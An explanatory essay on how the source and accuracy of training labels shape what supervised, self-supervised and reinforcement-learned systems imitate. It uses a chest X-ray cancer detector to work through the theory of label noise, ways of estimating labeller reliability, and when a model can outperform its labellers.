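# How the source and quality of training labels determine what learned systems imitate

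## Labels and three ways of training from data

Machine learning means building software from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe two kinds of task that suit it. The first is tasks that people do easily but cannot explain, such as reading handwriting. The second is tasks that most people cannot do, such as playing master-level chess, but whose results they can still judge as good or bad.

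In supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, every example comes with an answer, and training adjusts the program until its own answers match. The supplied answers may come from a doctor, a laboratory instrument, a billing record, or another program. The finished system reproduces the habits of that source, including ones that the system's designers never wanted and may not know about.

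A label is the answer attached to a training example, and the system learns to reproduce it. The labeller is whoever or whatever produced the label. The target behaviour is what the designers want the system to do, which can differ from what the labels record. Practitioners often call their labels the "ground truth", which makes this difference easy to forget. When designers cannot record the quantity that matters, they sometimes knowingly use a proxy label, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for it. For example, a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might train a system on the cost of each patient's care, because it has the bills. A label that is an action or a whole piece of writing, such as a chess move or a doctor's report, is usually called a demonstration.

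### Matching the labels

Suppose a hospital wants a program that uses chest X-rays to flag patients who have lung cancer. It has many old X-rays, each labeled "cancer" or "no cancer". The program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that computes a probability of cancer from the brightness of every pixel. The network has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start with arbitrary values, so at first the output is useless.

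Training repeats one cycle many times. The network produces an output for an image, and a loss function turns the gap between that output and the label into a number. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that makes the number smaller. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, stresses that this process is local, in that the adjustments respond to scores on individual examples and no one ever forms a general hypothesis about the task and tests it.

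Barto and Dietterich write the quantity that training makes small as an average over the *N* training examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, h(x_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an X-ray, $y_i$ its label, $h$ the network in its current state and $L$ the loss, which for a yes-or-no answer can be as simple as 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The labels are assumed to come from some function $f$, possibly with noise, such as a human judge's occasional errors. The best possible $h$ is then $f$, which represents the labeller. The target behaviour is not in the formula, and more training on the same labels will not add it.

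The usual test does not expose the gap either. Designers keep some labelled X-rays out of training and count how often the network's answers match the labels. This catches overfitting, where a network fits the quirks of its training images and does badly on new ones. But the held-back labels normally come from the same labeller as the training labels, so a network that scores 94 per cent has matched that labeller 94 per cent of the time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that this is different from being right about the patient that often.

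### The same X-rays with different labellers

Now keep the network and the images as they are, and change only where the labels come from.

If one radiologist labels every image, training pushes the network towards that radiologist's own version of the professional standard. For example, if the radiologist is quicker than most colleagues to call a faint shadow a nodule, the network learns to do the same.

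Using a panel dilutes the habits of individual readers. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, for example, the reference standard was the majority vote of three specialist chest radiologists. But panel members can disagree for several reasons. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) separates three: one reader overlooks something, such as a hairline fracture; readers draw the line in different places, such as how large a heart must be to count as enlarged; or everyone sees a patch but they disagree about what it is. The paper compares majority voting with a rule that counts a finding as present if any of the three readers reported it. If one reader spots a rib fracture and two miss it, majority voting gives the label "absent" and the other rule gives "present", from the same readings of the same image. A network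 trained on panel labels therefore learns the counting rule as well as the radiology. Kucharski makes this argument in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* about a model that classifies the emotions in online comments. He writes that the model at best learns the researchers' rule for combining judgements, and that it has no direct access to what the commenter felt.

With a biopsy, the labeller is a pathologist examining tissue, who may never see the X-ray. Training then pushes the network towards any feature of the image that correlates with cancer in the tissue, whether or not a radiologist would have noted it. In practice, biopsy labels are usually combined with radiologists' judgments. For *Deep learning-based algorithm for lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, researchers in Osaka collected X-rays from patients with lung cancer confirmed by pathology, and radiologists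 then marked where the cancer was on each image, so the labels still depended on radiologists' judgment of what the cancer looked like. Doctors also take biopsies only from people they already have some reason to worry about, so most of the population has no such label.

The patient could also be the labeller. If the labels are patients' own reports of pain or breathlessness, the same network trained on the same images learns to predict how people feel. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends such labels where they fit the purpose, and cites a project that trained on patients' reported knee pain instead of radiologists' arthritis grades. It argues that treating clinicians' readings as the truth limits the system to the clinician's performance. This is slightly too strong, since a clinician's random errors can average out in training. For lung cancer, however, the patient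 would be a poor labeller, because an early tumour often causes no symptoms. The best labeller therefore depends on the target behaviour.

Many large datasets use none of these directly and instead take their labels from written records. In *Development and validation of an abnormality-derived deep-learning diagnostic system*, medical specialists annotated 1,000 examples by hand from radiology reports and discharge diagnoses, and the developers used these to build software that extracted labels from the remaining records. The extracted labels therefore depend on what doctors wrote for other doctors, how the specialists interpreted it, and how well the software copied the specialists. Puche-Sarmiento, D'Souza and Osorio-Valencia (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, warn that developers often treat labels from reports as facts about the image. A radiologist who is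 checking for a broken rib may not mention a slightly enlarged heart, and the image can then enter the dataset labelled as normal.

None of this is limited to chest X-rays. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* trained the same network design on prostate scans separately with radiologists' labels and with labels from pathology. The resulting detectors did not always agree on where the cancer was.

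### What supervised learning takes for granted

Four assumptions lie behind the hope that a network which matches its labels will also do what its designers want.

1. The labels record the target behaviour. This fails when the hospital wants to find cancer and the labels record what one radiologist would have written.
2. Errors in the labels are rare or random. This fails when a labeller keeps making the same mistake on the same kind of image, because the network then has a pattern to copy.
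3. Each input has one right answer. This fails when competent radiologists disagree about an X-ray and none of them has slipped.
4. The inputs in training resemble those the system will meet in use. This fails when a network trained on patients already under suspicion goes to work screening healthy people, or when the hospital changes its scanner.

The assumption about errors needs two more definitions. A random error is a labelling mistake whose chance does not depend on the example, such as a slip of the mouse. A systematic error recurs on a recognisable kind of example, such as tumours that lie behind a rib. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, object that machine-learning research commonly treats all disagreement between labellers as noise. They borrow a model of error from survey research and psychological testing, fields that have long had to cope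 with unreliable answers:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the label that radiologist *i* gives X-ray *j* on occasion *t*, and $\mu_j$ is the true answer. The remaining terms are errors from different sources. $\beta_j$ comes from the image, which may be blurred or ambiguous enough to mislead every reader. $\rho_i$ comes from the radiologist's stable traits, such as expertise or a leaning towards one answer. $\sigma_{ijt}$ comes from the occasion, such as tiredness, hunger or a noisy room. Only this last term looks much like random error. This breakdown suggests that a panel vote helps with tired readers and with readers whose leanings differ, but does little when an image misleads everyone in the same direction, because the readers then agree on the wrong answer.

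Whether a question has one right answer depends on the subject. *Imprecise Oracles Impose Limits to Predictability in Supervised Learning* (Sifar and Srivastava, 2021) contrasts asking whether a picture contains an elephant, where nearly everyone agrees, with asking whether a tweet is toxic. It also studies choices between risky prospects, where people disagree with their own earlier answers to the same question. Chew and colleagues extend their model to contested subjects by letting the true answer differ between labellers. Kucharski lists the practical options for designers: name one expert and copy that person openly, declare the consensus to be the target, or train the model to predict the whole spread of answers. For an ambiguous X-ray, a model trained to predict the spread might output "two radiologists in three would call this a nodule", which a doctor might well find more useful than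 "yes".

Barto and Dietterich include resemblance in their definition by assuming that new inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training inputs. Because the loss is an average, common kinds of X-ray count for more than rare ones, so a network can do badly on an unusual presentation of cancer with little effect on its score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "out-of-distribution failure" for a system breaking down on inputs unlike any in its training.

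### Data that supply their own answers

Hiring radiologists to label data is slow and expensive, and for some purposes it isn't necessary. Self-supervised learning trains a system to predict one part of the data from another. For example, if the last word is hidden in a sentence from an old radiology report, "there is a small shadow in the left lung", the input is everything before that word and the label is "lung". Nearly every word in an archive of text can serve as a label in this way. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Rothschild gives image generators as a second example. Developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

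He counts both as supervised learning with free labels, and he is right about the mechanics, since the loss function and gradient descent are the same. But the answers come from a different source. A radiologist labelling images for the hospital is at least trying to answer the hospital's question. The people who wrote the archived reports were trying to inform a surgeon, protect themselves against a lawsuit, or finish a shift. A model trained on their reports learns to continue a report as they would have, so if they habitually left out small nodules, its most likely continuation will too.

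A language model outputs a probability for every possible next word, and a setting called the temperature controls how the next word is chosen. At a temperature of 1, the model samples words in proportion to their probabilities, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

### Scores instead of answers

Sometimes there is no answer to copy, either because nobody knows the right one or because writing it out would take too long. In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts, a grader (a person, program or model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The bars rate the spot where the caller is standing but don't show where the best spot is or which way to walk, so the caller has to try places and remember the good ones. In a supervised version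 of the problem, the caller would get a map with the best spots marked for a set of example locations.

For the hospital, this could mean a program that writes its own diagnosis for each X-ray and gets a point whenever a later biopsy confirms it. No one shows the program an example diagnosis. If a radiologist rates each write-up instead, the program earns points for whatever that radiologist rates highly, which may include a confident tone.

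A score can also provide very little information. In chess, Rothschild's example, the only signal may be a win or a loss after a long sequence of moves, which doesn't show which moves were good. One remedy is to train the program to predict how promising each position is, using its own estimates from later in the game as the labels. Rothschild takes this use of supervised learning inside reinforcement learning as evidence that one mechanism underlies most of modern AI. Barto and Dietterich accept that each method can use techniques from the other, but hold that there is no general way to convert one into the other because their goals differ. The goal of supervised learning is to reconstruct the labeller's function, while the goal of reinforcement learning is to find whatever earns the most reward.

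The grader is often based on human judgement. People are too slow to score millions of attempts, so developers collect preference labels, each recording which of two answers a rater thought better. They train a reward model on these labels to predict the raters' choices, then use it as the grader. This training is ordinary supervised learning, and all four assumptions apply to it. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace raters with a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

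### Base models and fine-tuning

Large systems now commonly go through more than one of these kinds of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual order. Developers first train a base model on a huge and varied collection of data, which for a language model means training it to predict text. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The report gives the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large body of radiological images. Reinforcement learning often follows. A finished chatbot's habits can therefore come from the people who wrote its training text, the people who wrote its demonstrations and the raters whose judgments trained its reward model, and its behaviour alone may not show which of them a given habit came from.

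In fine-tuning, another model often provides the labels. This model is usually more capable than the one being trained, an arrangement called distillation. When it is less capable, researchers call it a weak supervisor and call the model that trains on its labels the student.

| Method | Who supplies the signal | What training pushes the system towards | Whose mistakes can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
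| Supervised learning | The labeller | The answer the labeller would give | The labeller's |
| Self-supervised learning | The data, and so the people who wrote or recorded them | What those people would probably have written or recorded next | The authors', and those of whoever chose the data |
| Reinforcement learning | The grader | Whatever the grader scores highly | The grader's, including those of any raters it learned from |

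## What theory says a learner fits when labels are wrong

Suppose the hospital could collect unlimited labelled X-rays, and its network had enough parameters to represent any pattern in them. Theorists often start from this case because it isolates the effect of the labels from the chance errors of a small sample. What the network learns from the labels then depends on the loss function.

Take a large group of X-rays that the network cannot tell apart, 70 per cent with the label "nodule" and 30 per cent with the label "clear". The network has to give the whole group one output. The 0-1 loss charges 1 for every miss, so "nodule" costs 0.3 per image and "clear" costs 0.7, and training favours the commonest label. Under squared error, the network outputs a number $q$, "nodule" counts as 1 and "clear" as 0, and the charge is the square of the difference. The average charge is

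$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$, the mean of the labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting things into categories, charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label on the image. Its average is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

and this too is smallest at $q = 0.7$.

Squared error and cross-entropy teach a network different things when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose two in three readers record a certain kind of nodule as 8 mm and the third records it as 14 mm. A network that minimizes 0-1 loss predicts 8 mm. One that minimizes squared error predicts 10 mm, a size that nobody wrote down. One that minimizes cross-entropy, with a probability for every possible size, assigns two thirds to 8 mm and one third to 14 mm, which is the full distribution of the labels.

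Gradient descent can't use the 0-1 loss directly, because a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Designers therefore tend to train with cross-entropy and have the program report its most probable answer. With enough data, that answer is again the most common label for each kind of input. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) base their proof in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* on this fact. Wrong labels then lead the program to a wrong answer only on the kinds of input where the most common label is wrong.

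### Random errors

In the simplest case, labels are yes or no, and each is flipped with the same probability $n$. Angluin and Laird analysed this case in 1988, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out their argument.

Let $e$ be the true error of some rule for reading X-rays, meaning the share of patients it gets wrong. The rule can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens at rate $e(1-n)$, or the rule is right and the label is wrong, at rate $(1-e)n$. When both are wrong they agree, since there are only two answers. The total rate of disagreement is

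$$e(1-n) + (1-e)n = n + (1-2n)e$$

If 30 per cent of the labels are flipped, a rule with a true error of 5 per cent disagrees with 32 per cent of the labels, and a rule with a true error of 15 per cent disagrees with 36 per cent. The better rule disagrees with fewer labels. This holds for any two rules as long as $n$, the fraction of labels flipped, is below one half, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements picks the best rule. At exactly one half, every rule disagrees with half the labels, and nothing can be learned from them. Above one half, the better rule disagrees with more labels than the worse one.

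The cost is in data. Flipping has squeezed a gap of ten percentage points down to four, and in general it multiplies every gap by $1-2n$. A learner never has the exact disagreement rates, only estimates from a sample, and the chance variation in such estimates shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To see a gap half as wide, it needs four times as many examples. The data needed therefore grow as $1/(1-2n)^2$: about 6 times as much at 30 per cent flipped labels, 25 times at 40 per cent and 100 times at 45 per cent. For a finite list of $H$ candidate rules that includes a perfect one, Diochnos proves that

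$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2n)^2}\ln\frac{2H}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to get a true error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million rules, a target error of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 14,000 examples with clean labels and about 88,000 with 30 per cent flipped. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and Laird proved a tighter bound.

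The learner doesn't need to know $n$ in advance. A perfect rule disagrees with the labels at rate $n$, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules on a large sample estimates $n$. This works only if the candidates include a perfect rule and the label errors are random. Otherwise, a low disagreement rate is weak evidence of whether the rule or the labels are wrong where they differ.

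Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also be computationally hard, even with plentiful data. Diochnos gives the example of rules that require every feature on some list to be present. Picking the list with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists think none exists. But a different procedure, which uses statistics on each feature, learns these rules well from noisy labels in reasonable time.

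Some learning methods do not count disagreements with the labels. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) compared three older methods on simulated data in which 90 per cent of cases belonged to one class and 30 per cent of labels were flipped. Two of them, including one that takes a vote among the most similar training examples, came close to the lowest achievable error as the data grew. The paper also proves that random label errors can occasionally improve the voting method. The third method, linear discriminant analysis, did not recover however much data it had. It places its boundary using the average and size of each labelled class, and the flips distort both. Of the cases with the rarer label, 79 per cent actually belong to the more common class.

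The other case in which a learner picks up random errors is when the sample is small, because a large network can overfit to the wrong labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem that has eight possible inputs and a one-in-four chance of a wrong label. With four training examples, the learner sees no label for some of the inputs. With eight, one for each input, it copies every label and is right on 75 per cent of the inputs. With 32 examples, in the illustration, the right labels outnumber the wrong one on every input, so the learner gets all eight inputs right while matching only 75 per cent of its training labels.

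A learner can tolerate more label errors when there are more possible answers, provided the errors are spread among them. Suppose 60 per cent of the labels on images of handwritten digits are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine other digits, each wrong digit gets under 7 per cent of the labels, while the right one gets 40 per cent. Priebe and colleagues prove that a suitable network can tolerate evenly spread errors up to a rate of $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ answers, which is 90 per cent for digits. But if every mislabelled 3 is labelled 8, then 8 becomes the most common label for images of 3s once the error rate passes one half. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call this threshold the tipping point and show that it depends on how many wrong answers share the errors, not on the number of possible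 answers by itself.

### Errors that depend on the answer or on the case

Real labellers rarely err at one fixed rate. A radiologist may miss cancers more often than they report cancers that aren't there, so the chance of an error depends on the correct label. Theorists call this class-dependent noise.

Suppose labellers miss 40 per cent of cancers and never raise a false alarm. In a group of similar X-rays where a share $p$ of the patients have cancer, a share $0.6p$ will be labelled "cancer". "Cancer" is then the most common label only if $p$ is above 83 per cent, so a network trained on these labels will classify a patient with an 80 per cent chance of cancer as "clear".

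The bad labels don't change how the network ranks patients, because $0.6p$ rises whenever $p$ does. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) proves more generally that if the two error rates add up to less than one, the best test for the noisy labels is the best test for the true answers with a different threshold. A hospital that knew its labellers' miss rate could correct the network by lowering the cut-off from 50 per cent to 30. If it doesn't know the rate, the network's error could be as much as five times the lowest achievable, according to a formula that Priebe and colleagues quote from earlier work by Lugosi. The worst case is a hospital where every patient's chance of cancer is just under 83 per cent. Answering "cancer" every time would be wrong for about one patient in six, but the network answers "clear" every time and is wrong for about five in six. The same labels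 do no harm when the images make the diagnosis nearly certain, so that $p$ is always close to 0 or 1.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that both of these models ignore the properties of individual examples. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows for errors that depend on the image as well, such as those due to blur.

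Such input-dependent error is not necessarily worse than random error. If the chance of a wrong label varies from image to image but stays below one half on all of them, a condition Diochnos discusses as Massart noise, the most common label for each image is still the correct one. A flexible network with enough data will learn the correct labels, though it needs far more examples of the blurry images than of the sharp ones. A less flexible learner can choose the wrong rule. Suppose it has to choose between a rule that is wrong on 5 per cent of patients, all with sharp images and reliable labels, and a rule that is wrong on 8 per cent, all with blurry images whose labels are wrong 40 per cent of the time. The first rule's mistakes add 5 percentage points to its disagreement with the labels. The second rule's mistakes add only $0.08 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.4)$, or 1.6 points, so it matches the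 labels better even though it is wrong on more patients.

One kind of labelling error does not make labels less informative. An X-ray may not show for certain whether a patient has cancer. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients whose X-rays have a certain appearance have cancer, and that a labeller answers "cancer" for a random 70 per cent of these X-rays. The labeller will be wrong on 42 per cent of them, but the network will receive the same 70-to-30 mix of labels that biopsies would have given it. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2021) proves that labels of this kind carry as much statistical information as the true ones. In the paper's simulation of 500 cases, 24 per cent of the labels were wrong, mostly near the boundary between the classes. Several sets of such labels can carry more information than the single true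 set, because each true label is also only one random draw from the mix.

This depends on labellers whose answers follow the true odds. Ahfock and McLachlan require only that labellers follow the odds on average, but they still assume that difficulty is the only cause of error, that the labellers are about equally skilled and that none is malicious. They think these assumptions are more plausible for qualified experts in a medical study than for crowdsourcing that anyone can join. More accurate labels can therefore be less informative. A labeller who says "cancer" for every one of these X-rays is right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for one who follows the odds, but a network trained on those answers with cross-entropy will give a probability of cancer near 100 per cent when the true probability is 70 per cent.

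Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that no amount of data is enough when the labels for some inputs are wrong more often than right. Suppose there are two possible answers and such inputs make up a share $s$ of the total. Then for any method that uses only the noisy labels, there is some problem on which it has an extra error of at least $s/2$. A learner that was told which inputs these were and guessed on them would also have an extra error of $s/2$. Ordinary training that ignores the noise has an extra error of at most about $s$, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly the best available policy. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument.

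Priebe and colleagues conjecture the opposite, that when the noise isn't evenly spread, methods that estimate its structure will beat methods that ignore it. I don't think the two claims conflict.

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee concerns the worst case over every possible pattern of error. But a hospital that can safely assume a simple pattern, such as cancers being missed at a constant rate, can estimate that rate and adjust the threshold.

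### Deliberate errors

When someone corrupts labels on purpose, the harm depends mostly on what the attacker can choose. Suppose the attacker can choose whether to flip each label in a randomly chosen share $n$ of the examples. Sloan proved that learning from these labels is no harder than learning from labels flipped at random at the same rate. Each label the attacker leaves alone stays correct and gives the true rule one more agreement, so no bad rule can improve relative to it.

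An attacker who can replace the whole example is much more dangerous. Diochnos retells a proof by Kearns and Li in which two candidate rules differ only on one rare kind of X-ray, which makes up 5 per cent of X-rays. Chance determines which examples the attacker can replace, and the attacker replaces each of them with an X-ray of the rare kind that has the wrong label. If this happens to about 4.8 per cent of the examples, the rare kind appears equally often with each label. The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so collecting more of them won't help the learner tell which rule is right.

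The attacker can also do great damage with labels alone by choosing which ones to flip. To make a learner wrong on 10 per cent of cases, the attacker need only flip slightly more than half of the labels within that 10 per cent, or just over 5 per cent of all labels. Diochnos constructs such an example and classes it as poisoning rather than noise. Oyen and colleagues found, on artificial data, that errors aimed at clear-cut cases lowered accuracy significantly when only 10 or 20 per cent of labels were wrong.

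Honest labellers can produce the same pattern if they share a blind spot.

### Whether label accuracy caps model accuracy

A model can be more accurate than its labels, though people often say otherwise. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's X-rays are recognisably different from the rest, perhaps because the suspicious area lies behind a rib. The labellers are wrong on 60 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 labels, 40 of the 100 for the unusual X-rays are right and 810 of the other 900 are right, so the labels are 85 per cent accurate.

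A network that has learned to give the most common label is right on all 900 ordinary X-rays and wrong on all 100 of the others. It is 90 per cent accurate, which is better than its labels. It avoids the labellers' scattered mistakes but makes their habitual mistake every time, so the patients behind those 100 X-rays are worse off than with the labellers, who got 40 per cent of them right.

If we test the network on new labels from the same people, it matches the 810 correct labels on ordinary X-rays and the 60 wrong labels on the rest, so it scores 87 per cent. A perfect model would score 85 per cent, because it would match the same 810 labels but only the 40 correct ones on the rest.

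| Model | Right about the patient | Agrees with the labellers' test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 85% |
| Gives the commonest label | 90% | 87% |
| Gives each label as often as the labellers do | 85% | 79% |

Of the models here, only the one in the bottom row fits the common claim. It reproduces the labellers' whole distribution, including their scattered mistakes, so it is exactly as accurate as they are.

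A model that gives the most common label for each case can be only as accurate as that label, and this depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are. If 15 per cent of labels were wrong at random, the model could become perfect. At worst, the same number of errors would make up a little over half the labels on a little under 30 per cent of cases, and the model's accuracy would drop to about 70 per cent. In general, with two possible answers and a share $w$ of wrong labels below one half, unlimited data can lead to any accuracy from about $1-2w$ up to 1.

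It also matters that the difficult cases are recognisable, because a systematic error acts like a random one when nothing in the input distinguishes the cases it affects. If the network's images were too coarse to show the ribs, it could not separate the difficult tenth from the rest. If those cases were mixed evenly among the others, every group of similar images would have labels that were 85 per cent right, and the most common label in each group would be the right one.

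In a careful version of the claim about caps, Sifar and Srivastava argue that any report of a model's accuracy should take account of how noisy the labels are. They found that leading models predicted people's choices between gambles better than the same people's earlier choices did, which they consider odd. It is less odd if the model predicts the most common choice. Someone who picks a particular gamble 80 per cent of the time will repeat an earlier choice only 68 per cent of the time, while a model that always predicts that gamble will be right 80 per cent of the time. The noise still limits accuracy, because no model with the same information can correctly predict that person's individual choices more than 80 per cent of the time.

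### Errors in training labels and errors in test labels

Wrong training labels can change the model, whereas wrong test labels change only what people believe about it.

Random errors in test labels do fairly little harm. They lower the scores of all good models but preserve their ranking, and anyone who knows the flip rate can correct for them with the same formula as before. If 30 per cent of the test labels are flipped and a model disagrees with 36 per cent of the labels, its true error is $(0.36-0.3)/0.4$, or 15 per cent. Chen and colleagues extend part of this to tasks with more than two classes and error rates that differ by class. If a perfect model exists and the correct label is the most common one for every class, the perfect model gets the highest score, equal to 1 minus the share of wrong labels, and any model whose score approaches that maximum approaches perfect accuracy. They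 also calculate that, with 1,000 noisy test labels, there is a 99 per cent probability that a model's measured score overstates its long-run score on such labels by at most 4.8 points.

None of this helps the hospital with the blind spot. On its test, the flawed network scores two points higher than a perfect one would, and a larger test set would only make that ranking more certain. Estimating the noise from the lowest disagreement rate also fails. In this case 15 per cent of the labels are wrong and the network is wrong about one patient in ten, but the network disagrees with only 13 per cent of the labels. A designer who assumed random error would therefore conclude that 13 per cent of the labels were wrong and that the network was perfect.

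If only the training labels contain errors, testing the network against correct labels quickly reveals the problem. Of 200 randomly chosen patients, about 20 would have a suspicious area behind a rib, and their biopsy results would show that the network was wrong on all of them. If only the test labels contain errors, a network trained on correct labels may be perfect and still score 85 per cent, and its designers may waste months trying to fix it.

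### Estimating labellers' reliability from their agreement

Clean labels are often unavailable, so a way to estimate labellers' reliability from their answers alone would be useful. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where several people record an answer and nobody knows the true one.

The idea is easiest to follow with three labellers, two equally common answers, and a single accuracy for each labeller, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Assume that, given the true answer, the labellers make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so labellers 1 and 2 agree at the rate

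$$P_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

If $w_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for a perfect labeller, this simplifies to

$$2P_{12} - 1 = w_1w_2$$

Three labellers form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of cases, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The products $w_1w_2$, $w_1w_3$ and $w_2w_3$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $w_1^2 = 0.64$, so labeller 1 is 90 per cent accurate. The same method, which uses no true answers, gives accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent for labellers 2 and 3.

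The equations have a second solution, in which the accuracies are 10, 20 and 30 per cent, because labellers with these accuracies would agree with one another just as often. The data cannot rule this solution out, so a further assumption is needed. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ones: that every labeller does at least as well as chance, that the labellers do so on average, or that one particular labeller does.

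Dawid and Skene's full method allows any number of answers and gives each labeller a table of error rates, now called a confusion matrix, which holds the chance of each possible response for each true answer. This can represent a radiologist who misses many cancers but seldom raises a false alarm. The method starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates every labeller's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each true answer, giving more weight to reliable labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". In the example above, if labeller 1 says "cancer" and the other two say "clear", the first label gives odds of 9 to 1 for cancer and the other two together give odds of about 9.3 to 1 against. The method therefore puts the chance of cancer at 49 per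 cent, whereas a majority vote would return only "clear".

The weak point is the assumption that labellers make mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption, and a simplification that has still proved very useful. The assumption is false for the hospital's labellers, because X-rays with a suspicious area behind a rib mislead all of them. If three labellers each have the worked example's error rates and make mistakes independently except on those X-rays, any two agree on 79 per cent of cases. The three-labeller calculation then estimates their accuracy at 88 per cent, when it is really 85.

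The estimate gets worse the more often the labellers make the same mistake. If all three miss every case in that tenth, their true accuracy falls to 81 per cent, but they agree on all of those cases, so their estimated accuracy rises to 91 per cent. A 60 to 40 split on a recognisable group of X-rays is a warning that the group is difficult, but if the labellers are unanimous and wrong, their labels contain no sign of the error, and the hospital needs other evidence, such as a biopsy, a CT scan or the patient's later history.

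## When theory allows a learner to surpass its labellers

A network can be more accurate than its labels but less accurate than its best labeller. Suppose three radiologists, who are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time, each label a third of the X-rays. The labels are 70 per cent accurate, so a network that is right 80 per cent of the time beats its labels but not the first radiologist. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study when a model can outperform every one of its labellers. They first prove that it cannot do so if it samples each answer as often as the labellers give it.

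### Sampling an answer or choosing the likeliest one

The proof assumes $k$ labellers, each equally likely to label any given example, and a model trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data. Such a model learns the average of the labellers' habits:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that labeller $i$ gives the answer $y$ to the input $x$. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from this average, which is the same as picking a labeller at random and answering as that person would. Its expected score $R$, such as its accuracy, is therefore the average of the labellers' scores, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

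$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A network that sampled its answers in this way would match the three radiologists' average of 70 per cent. A bigger network or more X-rays wouldn't help, because the proof already allows the learner unlimited data and any function it needs.

Lowering the temperature can help a model surpass its labellers. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes the likely answers likelier. Suppose two labellers each give the right diagnosis 45 per cent of the time and a wrong one 55 per cent of the time, but their wrong diagnoses differ. Each labeller's most common answer is wrong, but when their answers are averaged, the right diagnosis has 45 per cent and the two wrong ones have 27.5 per cent each. A model that has learned this average gives the right diagnosis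 45 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 99 per cent of the time at 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best labeller if and only if it would also do so by always choosing the most likely answer. They treat that choice as a majority vote among the labellers. For example, three labellers might each have a fixed opinion about every kind of X-ray, with two possible answers, and each be right on 70 per cent of the kinds. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 34.3 per cent of the kinds and exactly two are right on another 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right on 78.4 per cent. With 11 such labellers, the majority is right on about 92 per cent. If the labellers are all wrong about the same kinds, the majority is right on only 70 per cent, however many labellers there are.

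Even when labellers err independently, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best labeller if that labeller is much better than the others. If three radiologists are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 79 per cent of the time, which is better than their average but worse than the first radiologist alone. Voting also lowers accuracy when labellers are wrong more often than right. Three independent labellers who are each right 40 per cent of the time have a majority that is right only 35 per cent of the time.

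Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner can surpass a single labeller whose mistakes are random errors rather than fixed opinions, because the best answer is still the most common one for every input.

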